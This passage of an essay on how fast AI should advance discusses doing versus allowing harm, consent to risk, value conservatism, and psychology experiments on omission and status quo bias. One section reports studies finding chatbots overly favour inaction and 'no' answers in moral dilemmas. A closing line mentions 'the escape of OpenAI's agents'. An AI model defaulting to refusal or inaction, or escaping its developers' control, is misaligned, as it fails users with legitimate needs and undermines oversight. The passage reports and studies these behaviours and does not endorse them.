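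A company can't escape responsibility by letting a project run on, either. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but doesn't, because she wants to reach her destination. He thinks she kills the person, because she wants the train to keep going. If she had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, he thinks she would only be letting the person die. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that leaves its automated research running because it wants the resulting model does the harm that research causes, rather than only allowing it.

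### When the people at risk also stand to gain

The man on the road in Rescue II gains nothing from his death, but AI might both endanger and cure the same people, which makes the constraint harder to apply.

This view gives little support to the parent in the opening section who refuses a medicine that is safer for the child than the illness. The parent has the authority to consent on the child's behalf, so Quinn and Woollard can both accept that this refusal is a mistake.

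But a benefit doesn't replace consent. A surgeon wrongs a competent adult by operating after she has refused, even if the operation is in her interest and goes perfectly. Woollard's idea that a person's body belongs to them explains why. A surgeon may have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but most of the people whom superintelligence would endanger could say what they think.

They would also disagree, because under Bostrom's timing formula people with little time left should accept a much higher risk than people with decades ahead of them. If a developer launches as soon as the risk is acceptable for an old man, it endangers a young woman for his sake, before launching is in her interest. She is then in much the same position as the man on the road, though unlike him she might benefit.

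Letting everyone veto any risk to themselves would be absurd, because one person could then ground every aeroplane that might fall on his house. Woollard's limited exceptions might cover aeroplanes, since the risk to people on the ground is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from a society that allows flying. An exception for a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be much harder to justify. A dying patient who might gladly accept that chance for herself can't accept it on her neighbours' behalf.

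### When a government decides

Foot's reply to Rachels suggests that a government has a poor excuse if it leaves AI companies alone and then says it only allowed the harm they did. Jones had a duty to look after his cousin, and governments have a duty to protect their citizens. They also have some duty to protect them from disease, which AI might help them do, so this doesn't automatically favour restricting AI.

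Whether a ban harms the patients who miss a cure depends on how we classify someone who prevents a rescue. In a case from Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net beneath him, and the man's enemy takes it away. Most people would say the enemy kills him. In another case, your accountant is about to send a tenth of your income to a starving village by mistake, and you phone to stop him. Here you seem only to allow the villagers to die.

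McMahan thinks that removing protection merely allows harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either still needs something from you or hasn't started working. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, but he too thinks it is worse than allowing harm when the resources the victim needs aren't yours. Private companies own the chips and employ the researchers that might produce a cure, so on both views a government needs a stronger justification for banning their work than for refusing to fund it.

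Blocking a rescue doesn't always wrong the people who would have been saved, however. If a bystander in Rescue II blocks the road so that the jeep can't run over the trapped man, the five drown, but the bystander hasn't wronged them, because they had no right to a rescue that involved killing him. Likewise, if a developer has no right to impose a certain risk, patients can't complain that the government stopped the developer. If the risk is small enough for the developer to take, they have a much better complaint. The morality of a ban therefore depends largely on whether the developer was entitled to go ahead.

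Governments may also do things that private citizens may not, as Quinn's example of the police suggests. They can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run on evidence that wouldn't entitle a neighbour to break in. An elected government might even be able to accept some risks on its citizens' behalf, as it does when it builds a motorway. But it has no authority to accept risks on behalf of foreigners, whom an AI catastrophe might also harm.

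### Preferring what already exists

A separate argument for favouring the status quo doesn't depend on who causes harm. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to our wishes.

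Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this idea to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. (He doesn't define a bias as irrational. Under the definition used here, he is arguing that some preferences for the status quo are not biases.) In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. The new children may be just as wonderful, but they don't make up for the ones who died. Nebel thinks we have a similar reason to preserve great works of art, cultures and institutions, even if slightly better ones would replace them.

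Conservatism applies only when a change would destroy something valuable. Nebel, for example, imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right without any accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive on it now.

Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could therefore answer the reversal test by saying that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel thinks this is only a partial defence, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh this damage. He also thinks that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better, a possibility that Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside. Suppose you could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Nebel finds it plausible that the world is better if you let the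 strangers die, because you have acted rightly. If he is right, moral constraints matter even to people who only want to compare outcomes.

*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that people have a known irrational attachment to the status quo, and that conservatism turns this attachment into a theory. The worry is reasonable, since Cohen relies on intuitions that the bias might produce. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's cases have a simpler explanation. A famous painting may be valuable partly because of its history, which no replacement can share. If so, the replacement isn't more valuable, and we don't need a special principle to explain why we should keep the original. This explanation works less well for Job, who surely doesn't love his children for their historical significance. Nebel himself warns that people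 may use conservatism as a rationalisation, and he denies that it gives us any reason to preserve injustice or harm.

If pace means the speed at which AI capabilities advance, conservatism gives little reason to preserve the present pace, because hardly anyone cherishes a speed for its own sake. People do cherish particular languages, crafts and communities, and AI could transform these even if it never advanced faster than it does now. Nebel accepts that leaving things alone can sometimes destroy something valuable, in which case a conservative has a reason to step in. Someone who wants to keep the world roughly as it is should therefore worry about a process that is rapidly changing it, however long that process has been going on.

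Nebel's principle covers practices as well as objects, and AI research may be a valuable tradition too, so the principle might give us a reason not to abolish it. But researchers can continue a tradition while publishing fewer breakthroughs a year, so the principle doesn't give us much reason to oppose a slowdown.

Conservatism also counts against replacing people with machines, even if the machines would have better lives. But it doesn't always favour caution, because the people alive today are irreplaceable too. Millions of them die each year, and the birth of other people doesn't make up for those deaths. A conservative therefore has a reason to want cures soon, but also a reason not to risk everyone's life to get them.

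## Experiments on how people judge harmful acts and omissions

Some parents refuse vaccines that would make their children safer. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron suggested that omission bias was one reason and ran several experiments to test the idea. The choice they studied resembles the AI company's in the opening example, because in both cases acting will save some people and may kill others.

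### Vaccines that kill some children and save more

Ritov and Baron told people to imagine that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. People then named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate.

A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000 children. But *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarizes the study as finding that most people set their limit well below 9. Among these people, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, even though her child's risk of death without it is 10 in 10,000.

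One way to describe this is to suppose that she counts a death from the vaccine as w deaths from flu. If the vaccine kills v children in 10,000, she accepts it when

w × v < 10.

A limit of 5 means that the weight w is 2, even though both risks fall on her own child. No finite weight describes the people who refused to accept any risk from the vaccine.

The bias shrank sharply when Ritov and Baron said that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu. Without being told this, people may therefore have been objecting to the deaths of children who would have lived without the vaccine.

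In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues tested whether answers about an imaginary epidemic relate to what parents really do. They sent surveys to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against vaccinating children for whooping cough. Mothers who showed the bias tended to be more resistant to the vaccine. This is a useful link to real behaviour, but it is only a correlation, and the magazine's subscribers may not be typical parents.

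Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb challenged this research in a 2003 paper that asked where the "omission" and the "bias" were in vaccination decisions. They thought the evidence for a general omission bias was weak. One complaint was that naming a maximum acceptable death rate is a strange and difficult task, and that it would be better to ask people whether they would vaccinate. Vaccination is also a complicated subject because some people have fixed beliefs about life and death and won't consider any option that might kill a child.

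The complaint about the task is a good one, since someone who answers "5" might be leaving a margin for error because she doesn't fully trust the figure of 10. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments in which they still found the bias. They accepted that people differ a lot and that some lean towards action, but argued that omission bias would matter even if only a minority had it. That seems right about vaccines, since a disease can spread when only a minority refuse them.

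### The tennis player and the salad dressing

The best-known experiment on omission bias, which involves no probabilities, appears in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991). Spranca, Minsk and Baron told 57 students a story about John, a good amateur tennis player who has to play the professional Ivan Lendl in the final of a club tournament. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. At dinner the night before the match, he hopes Lendl will eat the dressing and be up half the night with a stomach ache.

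In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it on his own and John says nothing, although he knows a warning would change Lendl's mind. In both endings, Lendl gets ill and John wins the match.

The students read the endings side by side and rated how immoral John was in each. Thirty-seven of them (65%) thought keeping quiet was less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one thought it was worse. The results were similar for a story about a woman who sees a car accident and either lies to the police or doesn't tell them what she saw. Students who distinguished between the act and the omission in these stories rated the act an average of 28 points lower on a 100-point scale, though five of them separated the two by a single point.

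The students may have judged recommending the dressing more harshly because they thought it showed a stronger desire to make the opponent ill. Spranca and colleagues tried to rule this out by counting anyone who gave intention as a reason as having rated the endings equally. They also ran a second experiment in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still thought that speaking was more immoral, and none thought it was less immoral.

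That is 30%, compared with 65% in the first experiment. The researchers had also changed the questions and left out what happened to Lendl, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to intention. But much of what looks like omission bias may come from guesses about people's intentions. In real life these guesses are often sensible, because people who fail to prevent harm may not have noticed it.

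Another experiment put people in the position of the person deciding. An infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In other versions, the two risks were swapped. Forty-eight people rated both options as a doctor, as a patient and as a public health official, using positive numbers for good decisions and negative numbers for bad ones. Their average ratings were:

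| Who decides | Do nothing (15% risk) | Treat (15% risk) | Do nothing (20% risk) | Treat (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 63 | 53 | −38 | −52 |
| Patient | 61 | 49 | −35 | −52 |
| Public health official | 62 | 46 | −38 | −68 |

When the risk was the same, people rated treatment about 16 points lower than doing nothing. But the size of the risk mattered far more. When treatment was safer, people preferred doing nothing in only 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). Most people who judge acts more harshly would still choose the act if it were safer.

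A version of the trolley problem gave a similar result. A runaway train is heading for some workers, and a mechanic can switch it to a track with a different number of workers on it. Of 32 people, 21 thought that steering the train towards three men was worse than leaving it on course for three. But only a few gave the difference between acting and not acting at least as much weight as the number of men in danger.

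### How large is the effect?

*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, who still judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Each participant read only one version of each story, because critics suspected that people had separated acts from omissions after reading both versions side by side and feeling that they ought to find a difference.

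The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual answers vary. In the tennis story, people who read that John recommended the dressing gave him about 11 more points for immorality, out of 100, than people who read that he kept quiet. The standard deviation was about 25 points, which makes d about 0.45. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would judge John more harshly than a random person from the second about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

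In the story about the witness, d was 0.47. The researchers also measured responsibility by asking how much compensation the victim should get. On that measure, d was 0.53 for the tennis story and 0.40 for the witness story. These are moderate differences. People still didn't excuse the omissions. When John's plan worked, they rated the immorality of his silence at 64 out of 100 on average.

Showing each person a single version makes the experiment more like ordinary life, but it brings back the problem of intention. People thought John and the witness meant more harm when they acted than when they kept quiet (d between 0.28 and 0.58). So the replication confirms that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but it is less useful for deciding whether they are biased. A person who thinks John meant more harm has a reason to judge him more harshly, even if she is wrong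 about what he meant.

Psychologists had usually found that people expect to regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, about two thirds of students thought that an investor who missed a larger profit by switching shares would feel worse than one who missed it by keeping the shares they had. Jamison and colleagues expected the same pattern, but people thought that John and the witness would regret keeping quiet slightly more than acting. The differences were small (d = 0.18 and 0.26), and the one in the tennis story could easily be due to chance.

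One explanation is that the more villainous someone seems, the less remorse people expect him to feel. Another is that they thought John would regret not having done more to win. Either way, a legislator who honestly tries to choose well is more like the investor than like John, so this result is a weak reason to doubt that fear of regret makes legislators cautious.

The effect extends beyond violence and cheating at tennis. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (2012) covers twelve offences, including some involving sex, food, property and group loyalty, and people judged all twelve less wrong when they happened by omission.

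In 2022, Yeung, Yay and Feldman published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. They collected 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average of g = 0.45. Hedges' g is nearly the same as d, with a small correction because d tends to be too high in studies with few participants. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anything from slight to fairly large. There were also some signs of publication bias, which happens when researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished. If that happened here, 0.45 is probably too high.

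Yeung and colleagues also found a weaker effect on people's decisions than on their moral judgments. This fits the brain infection experiment, in which people rated treatment lower but usually chose it when it was safer. The difference matters for the argument about AI because a voter might blame a company more for a death it causes than for one it fails to prevent, yet choose the policy she expects to save more lives.

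### Why people judge acts more harshly

Of the students who read about John, 26 showed omission bias and answered the questions about causation clearly. Twenty-two of these said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing than when he kept quiet, and that this justified their different ratings. One student said that John, when he keeps quiet, "doesn't plant the seed" but "just lets it grow". In that case, Lendl's own choice of dressing is another obvious cause of his stomach ache.

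Spranca and colleagues think this is a mistake when the person knows what will happen. In their view, what matters is whether Lendl would have stayed well if John had chosen differently, and he would have. Someone who thinks doing harm is morally different from allowing it will disagree, so the experiment can't settle whether these students were biased, but it does show that most of them had a reason for their ratings. Jamison and colleagues found a weaker link with causation, but they asked whether John understood that his behaviour would affect Lendl, which is a question about what he knew.

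A different explanation is that people treat doing nothing as the baseline and weigh what an act adds and removes. If losses feel worse than gains of the same size, a treatment that removes a 20% risk and adds a 15% risk can seem worse than no treatment. This could explain why many parents would accept a vaccine risk only up to about half the risk of the flu. But it can't easily explain why some would accept no vaccine risk at all, unless they gave no weight to the deaths the vaccine prevents.

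People may also judge acts more harshly because more rules forbid them. Rules forbid lying to the police and poisoning your opponent, but it is less clear whether you have to warn him about the salad dressing. One of the students said that Lendl was responsible for asking what was in it. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter argued in *Is There Really an Omission Effect?* (2016) that earlier researchers had compared acts that broke one rule with omissions that broke a weaker rule or none. When Willemsen and Reuter made the rules equivalent, the difference in people's judgments disappeared.

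This result suggests that people have no general tendency to excuse omissions. A lifeguard who watches a child drown has broken a rule that everyone knows, and few people would judge her less harshly because she did nothing. However, rules alone can't easily explain the vaccine experiment, because if parents have a duty to keep a child safe, it applies equally whether the danger comes from flu or from the vaccine.

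People may also benefit from choosing omissions. *The omission strategy* proposes that people prefer to do harm by omission because they know others will condemn them less for it. For example, a doctor who knows that a treatment is slightly safer than doing nothing might still not offer it, because patients sue over treatments that go wrong. This would protect her but leave the patient at slightly greater risk. Teaching her about omission bias wouldn't help much, because she already understands the risks, but changing what she can be sued for might.

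### When people prefer to act

People are sometimes too keen to act. Michael Bar-Eli, Ritov and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks in top football leagues and championships for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007). The goalkeepers jumped left or right about 94% of the time, although 29% of the kicks went to the centre. They saved about a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre and around 13% when they jumped.

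The goalkeepers stayed still only 18 times, so the figure of a third is very rough. If they did it more often, players would stop kicking to the centre. Even so, 6% seems low. The researchers think this is because everyone expects a goalkeeper to jump. When he lets in a goal, he looks more foolish if he stood still than if he dived the wrong way, which at least shows that he tried.

In 2000, Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser found signs of action bias in surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions. They suggested that people like to make improvements themselves, even when this isn't the best choice. For example, a minister might prefer to open a new nature reserve rather than leave a healthy forest alone, because the minister can publicly take credit for the reserve.

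Whether people lean towards acting or not acting therefore seems to depend partly on what others expect of them. This makes it harder to say which way AI developers lean. Building a dangerous model is an act, so omission bias would make a developer hesitate. But developers are paid to build things, and an engineer who spends a year deciding not to train a model may feel, like the goalkeeper who didn't jump, that they haven't done what was expected of them.

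### Do language models have the same bias?

Many people, including some who work in government, now ask chatbots for moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether AI models give the same kind of answers as people. They first gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

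Suppose you hate your job, but it helps a lot of people, and you ask a chatbot whether to quit or stay. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people facing questions like this chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before.

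The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. When the researchers reversed questions based on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, human participants' answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Companies may have introduced these biases while trying to make their models behave well. Cheung and colleagues compared a basic version of Llama 3.1, which had only learned to predict text, with the version that Meta had trained further as a chatbot. The chatbot had both biases and the basic version had neither. This comparison covered only one family of models, so other companies' training may have had different effects.

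Newer models seem less biased, although they still show some bias. Lee and colleagues, who wrote the paired dilemmas about the injured deer, tested five models besides their main eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended doing nothing in both versions of a dilemma 18% of the time, Grok 4.3 12%, and GLM-4.6 25%. Among all thirteen models, the rate varied from 6% to 55%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for a small version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for a large one.

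These percentages overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary conversation, because Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. When they drew dilemmas at random from their full collection, the average for the five extra models fell from 17% to under 8%. Some models also erred in the other direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates of omission bias, at 6%, but recommended intervening in both versions of a dilemma 23% of the time. In the deer dilemma, a model that did this would recommend that the friend kill the deer if he was waiting for permission, but stop if he was about to kill it.

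A more serious problem with this test is that "no" always means leaving things alone, so a model that merely favours the word "no" will appear to have omission bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, varying the wording of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" when it answered without reasoning first. Once Huang had allowed for the words and their order, it had almost no preference for rejecting a proposal. Some of its 18% in the earlier test could therefore come from a preference for the word "no".

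Huang found that reasoning often reduced these effects but didn't reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 showed little bias of any kind when it reasoned as much as possible. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in a simple test with reversed questions, but it actually tended to approve of whatever the question proposed. Huang didn't measure omission bias, so these results don't show whether the newest models prefer inaction.

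A simple improvement would be to let models answer in their own words. When Huang did this, the models took a side 97.5% of the time, and two other AI models that read the answers almost always agreed on which one. Nobody knows yet how much harm a biased answer does. Maximilian Maier, one of the 2025 study's researchers, told Dolan that they hadn't examined whether people act on the models' advice.

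### From vaccines to AI policy

In the experiments on people, the possible harms were a stomach ache, an unfair fine, brain damage and the deaths of a few workers or children. Participants usually knew the exact risks or outcomes. But nobody knows the probability that an advanced AI model will cause a catastrophe, or how many patients it would save.

Uncertainty may make omission bias stronger. Ritov and Baron found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous. If the same is true of AI, people will be more hesitant to build a model when they don't know how dangerous it is. But a legislator who wants to restrict AI doesn't know what her law will do either, and she may leave things as they are because she worries that it will delay cures or help another country get ahead. The same reaction to uncertainty could therefore make both AI development and its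 regulation too slow.

Governments also decide for millions of people, and it isn't obvious whether doing so weakens or strengthens the bias. In the experiment with the brain infection, the gap between acting and not acting was largest when people imagined being a public health official, but the differences between the roles could have been due to chance. Scientific American describes a larger study, in which 2,400 people considered a flu with a 10% chance of killing them and a vaccine with a 5% chance. People who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than people choosing for themselves.

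That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that responsibility for others can make people more willing to take the smaller risk. However, a real official might have to face the families of anyone the vaccine kills, unlike a volunteer playing a medical director. If people choose omissions to avoid condemnation, the official therefore has more reason to do nothing. But if Willemsen and Reuter are right about rules, giving a particular official a clear duty to prevent AI disasters would make people less forgiving if she did nothing.

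AI could also cure some of the people it endangers. The vaccine experiment suggests that people object less to a risk when they think its victims would have died anyway. An AI catastrophe would kill young and healthy people along with those already ill, so most people would not think of its victims this way.

The effect size d = 0.45 describes how far apart two groups' ratings are and can't be converted into a number of lives, so it would be a mistake to use it to correct someone's views about AI. The vaccine experiment comes closer to giving a usable number, because the reluctant parents acted as if a death they caused was about twice as bad as one they allowed. In the opening example, directors who gave double weight to the deaths they cause would wait a year if it cut the risk by more than one in 16,000, instead of one in 8,000. People's estimates of how much a year's delay would reduce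 the risk differ by far more than a factor of two. But a director who thought like the parents who refused any risk from the vaccine would not build the model if there was any chance it would kill someone, however many patients were waiting.

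## Experiments on status quo bias, and what surveys on AI can show

A parent who refuses a vaccine is both doing nothing and keeping things as they are, so we can't tell from her refusal whether she prefers inaction or the status quo. With AI the two can conflict, because holding an accelerating technology at today's speed takes action.

### The same options with a different label

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle. In the neutral version, the students chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of these, and the students could keep it there or switch. The tax and commission on switching were insignificant, so anyone who cared only about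 risk and return should have chosen the same investment in every version.

Students tended to choose an option more often when it was the status quo. When the great-uncle already held municipal bonds, 47% chose them, compared with 32% in the neutral version and 21% when he held something else. These groups were small (only 19 students read that he held the bonds), but the pattern recurred in questions about job offers, the colour of a car and a road safety budget. In all, 486 students took part. In the questions with four options, 17 of the 24 options showed the same order of popularity across the three versions as the bonds did.

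Let N be the share of people who choose an option when nothing is labelled as existing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that

share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N,

share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83N.

This is what would happen if 17% of people chose whatever already existed and the other 83% ignored the label. Real people probably don't divide so neatly, but it gives a sense of the size of the effect. An option that half of people would otherwise choose gets about 59% when it is the status quo and 41% when it is the alternative. The label helps unpopular options most. It raises an option at 10% to about 25%, but an option at 80% to only about 83%.

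When the researchers explained the results, most students readily accepted that people behave this way but slightly doubted that they did so themselves.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of Americans, one of 311 people and one of 316. The participants had to show that they understood each situation before they saw the options. The bias appeared in three of the four questions. In the question about the road safety budget, the odds that people would choose a particular split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the existing one as when another split was. (Odds are the chance of choosing something divided by the chance of not choosing it.)

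The exception was the colour of a car, where the researchers found little or no bias. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and she knows exactly what she will get. Someone changing jobs might have to move house and could end up with an awful boss, even if the question doesn't mention either. So some of what looks like bias in the other questions may be a sensible response to difficulties and risks that people assumed were there. People would probably make many such assumptions when answering questions about AI.

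### How much water should the town get?

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions is especially useful for thinking about pace because it concerns a quantity. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farms during a drought. They all got the same information about how much water each side needed, but they read different accounts of how many acre-feet the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought.

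| Previous allocation to the town | Chose less | Chose the same | Chose more | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 21% | 76% | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 35% | 48% | 17% | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 200,000 |

Raising the previous allocation by 200,000 acre-feet raised the average choice by 47,000, about a quarter as much. The increase would have been about zero if everybody had ignored the previous allocation, and the full 200,000 if everybody had copied it.

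The last row shows that a large majority can want change even when the status quo is influencing them. Of the students who read that the town had received 300,000 acre-feet, 94% wanted to give it less, but they still gave it more on average than the other groups did. A poll of only this group would have shown overwhelming support for a cut and no sign of status quo bias.

The influence may be partly rational. A new commissioner might reasonably suspect that her predecessor knew something about the town, and so treat the old allocation as advice.

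Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked about a change in both directions. Students ran a consulting firm that could move between an old building and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those who started in the old building were willing to pay more rent for the new one, on average by about 10% of the higher rent. Those who started in the new building wanted a discount of about 22% to move to the old one. Both groups thought the new building was better, but those who would be giving it up valued the difference about twice as much.

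People can also stick with an old decision after the conditions that justified it have changed. In another question, students leased planes for an airline for two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. When the first year's forecast was bad, 43% leased the larger fleet. When a bad forecast followed a good year, 57% did. Only 51 students answered this version, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it is reasonable to worry that a government could keep AI rules it chose when AI was advancing much more slowly.

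### Power cuts and car insurance

People may behave differently when the decision affects their own lives. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how much Californian households valued a reliable electricity supply. Some had a much more reliable supply than others. All the households ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had, and were told that their answers would help to set company policy.

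*Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that 60.2% of the households with reliable electricity put their own service first. Only 5.7% preferred the other group's service, although it would have cut their bills by 30%. Among the households with unreliable electricity, 58.3% put their own service first, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service at a 30% higher price. The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, so it is hard to believe that each group happened to have the service that suited it.

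The households with frequent power cuts may have learned to live with them. Someone who already owns torches and a camping stove has less reason to pay for a better supply. Kahneman and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. But it can't explain the inheritance question, because the great-uncle's bonds were imaginary and nobody had time to get used to them. Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky also found strong resistance to change among electricity customers in Israel, in *Response bias in a conjoint analysis of power outages*, though it varied with the kind of person they asked.

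New Jersey and Pennsylvania provided another comparison around 1990, when their car insurance had different defaults. New Jersey drivers got cheap insurance with a limited right to sue unless they paid extra for the full right. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they gave it up for a lower price. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept the full right, but only 20% of New Jersey drivers bought it. Drivers in the two states may differ in other ways, but an earlier experiment that gave each default to a different group also found that more people chose the full right when it was the default (53%) than when it wasn't (23%).

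In both states, however, drivers could keep the standard policy by doing nothing. Those who kept it may have liked what they had, or may never have got round to filling in the form.

### Why people stay where they are

The best-known explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to some students and asked for the lowest price they would accept for them. They offered other students a choice between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the typical student without one preferred the cash once it reached $3.12. If losses count about twice as much as gains, someone comparing two equally good options will stay with the one she has, because switching means losing its advantages.

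Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, thinks people stick with the status quo because they need a reason to act and often have no clear preference between two options, which is a simpler explanation than loss aversion. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being offered a quarter from the other city in exchange. More than 85% said they would keep their own coin. Loss aversion can't easily explain this, because swapping one quarter for another isn't a loss.

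Keeping what you have is reasonable when there is nothing to gain by switching, so the coin experiment doesn't show that people are biased. Gal must also claim that people's preferences are vague. For example, someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7. She would then refuse both to buy the mug for $4 and to sell it for $6.

Gal's explanation suggests that the label matters most to people who haven't made up their minds. Samuelson and Zeckhauser similarly found that the bias was weaker when people had a stronger preference. People who have never thought about how fast AI should advance might accept any speed as normal, but the present speed probably won't matter to those who fear extinction or are waiting for a cure.

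Xiao and colleagues list several other possible causes of status quo bias. People tend to like things more after seeing them often, and they assume that whatever has lasted must be good. They invent reasons for their past choices, and they find it unpleasant to compare difficult options. Several of these causes could act together. Transition costs and uncertainty can also be good reasons to keep the status quo, as Bostrom and Ord accept.

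### When keeping things the same requires action

In 1992, Ritov and Baron separated omission bias from status quo bias by changing what people had to do to keep the status quo. In Baron and Ritov's summary of the results, people who had to act to keep what they had favoured doing nothing and losing it. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. Much of what earlier researchers had called status quo bias therefore seemed to be a preference for doing nothing.

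In a 1994 study that Baron and Ritov also describe, Schweitzer agreed that people prefer inaction even when neither option keeps the status quo. But Schweitzer also found that people sometimes prefer the status quo when both options require action. Each tendency therefore seems able to occur without the other.

Baron and Ritov looked for both omission bias and status quo bias in the same experiment. They asked 89 people to imagine taking a drug for high cholesterol. Their cholesterol would change over the next year whether they kept the drug or switched to another with the same price and side effects. In some questions they had to choose one drug or the other, and in others the pharmacy would keep supplying the old drug unless they asked the doctor to change the prescription.

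When the old drug would arrive automatically, 44% of people tended to rate keeping it above switching, and 22% tended to do the opposite. When people had to choose, the figures were 30% and 25%, a difference too small to show a bias. People preferred to leave the prescription alone but had no clear attachment to the drug itself.

Another of their experiments is closer to the question of AI's speed. Sixty-three people played a government official deciding whether to change a trade policy that affected unemployment in one industry. In some cases, unemployment would stay at its present rate only if the official changed the policy. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated a decision about 7 points higher on average when it kept unemployment at its present rate. The difference was about 8 points in similar questions about the interest on a pension fund. So people had some attachment to the present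 number, even apart from any preference for inaction. But the attachment was weak, since the better of two outcomes usually scored at least 50 points more than the worse one.

*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) lists a third tendency, default bias, which is a preference for whatever will happen if nobody chooses otherwise. When AI development is accelerating, this bias favours letting it accelerate.

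Earlier decisions can affect later ones too. Feldman and colleagues describe "inaction inertia", in which people who have missed a good opportunity become less willing to take a slightly worse one. A shopper who missed a half-price sale may refuse to buy the same coat at 20% off, even though she still wants it. A government that could have regulated AI easily in 2023 might likewise resist doing it now that it is harder. But when things have already gone badly, people expect someone to respond, and Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in 2002 that they may then regret inaction more than action. The escape of OpenAI's agents could have had this effect on some legislators.

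Officials also have to answer for their decisions. The title of Tetlock and Boettger (1994) states their main conclusion: *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*. This would explain why an official might refuse a change that would save more people than it harmed, since the people it harmed could blame her. With AI, different changes would harm different people, so accountability could make a regulator too slow to approve a model and a legislator too slow to restrict one.

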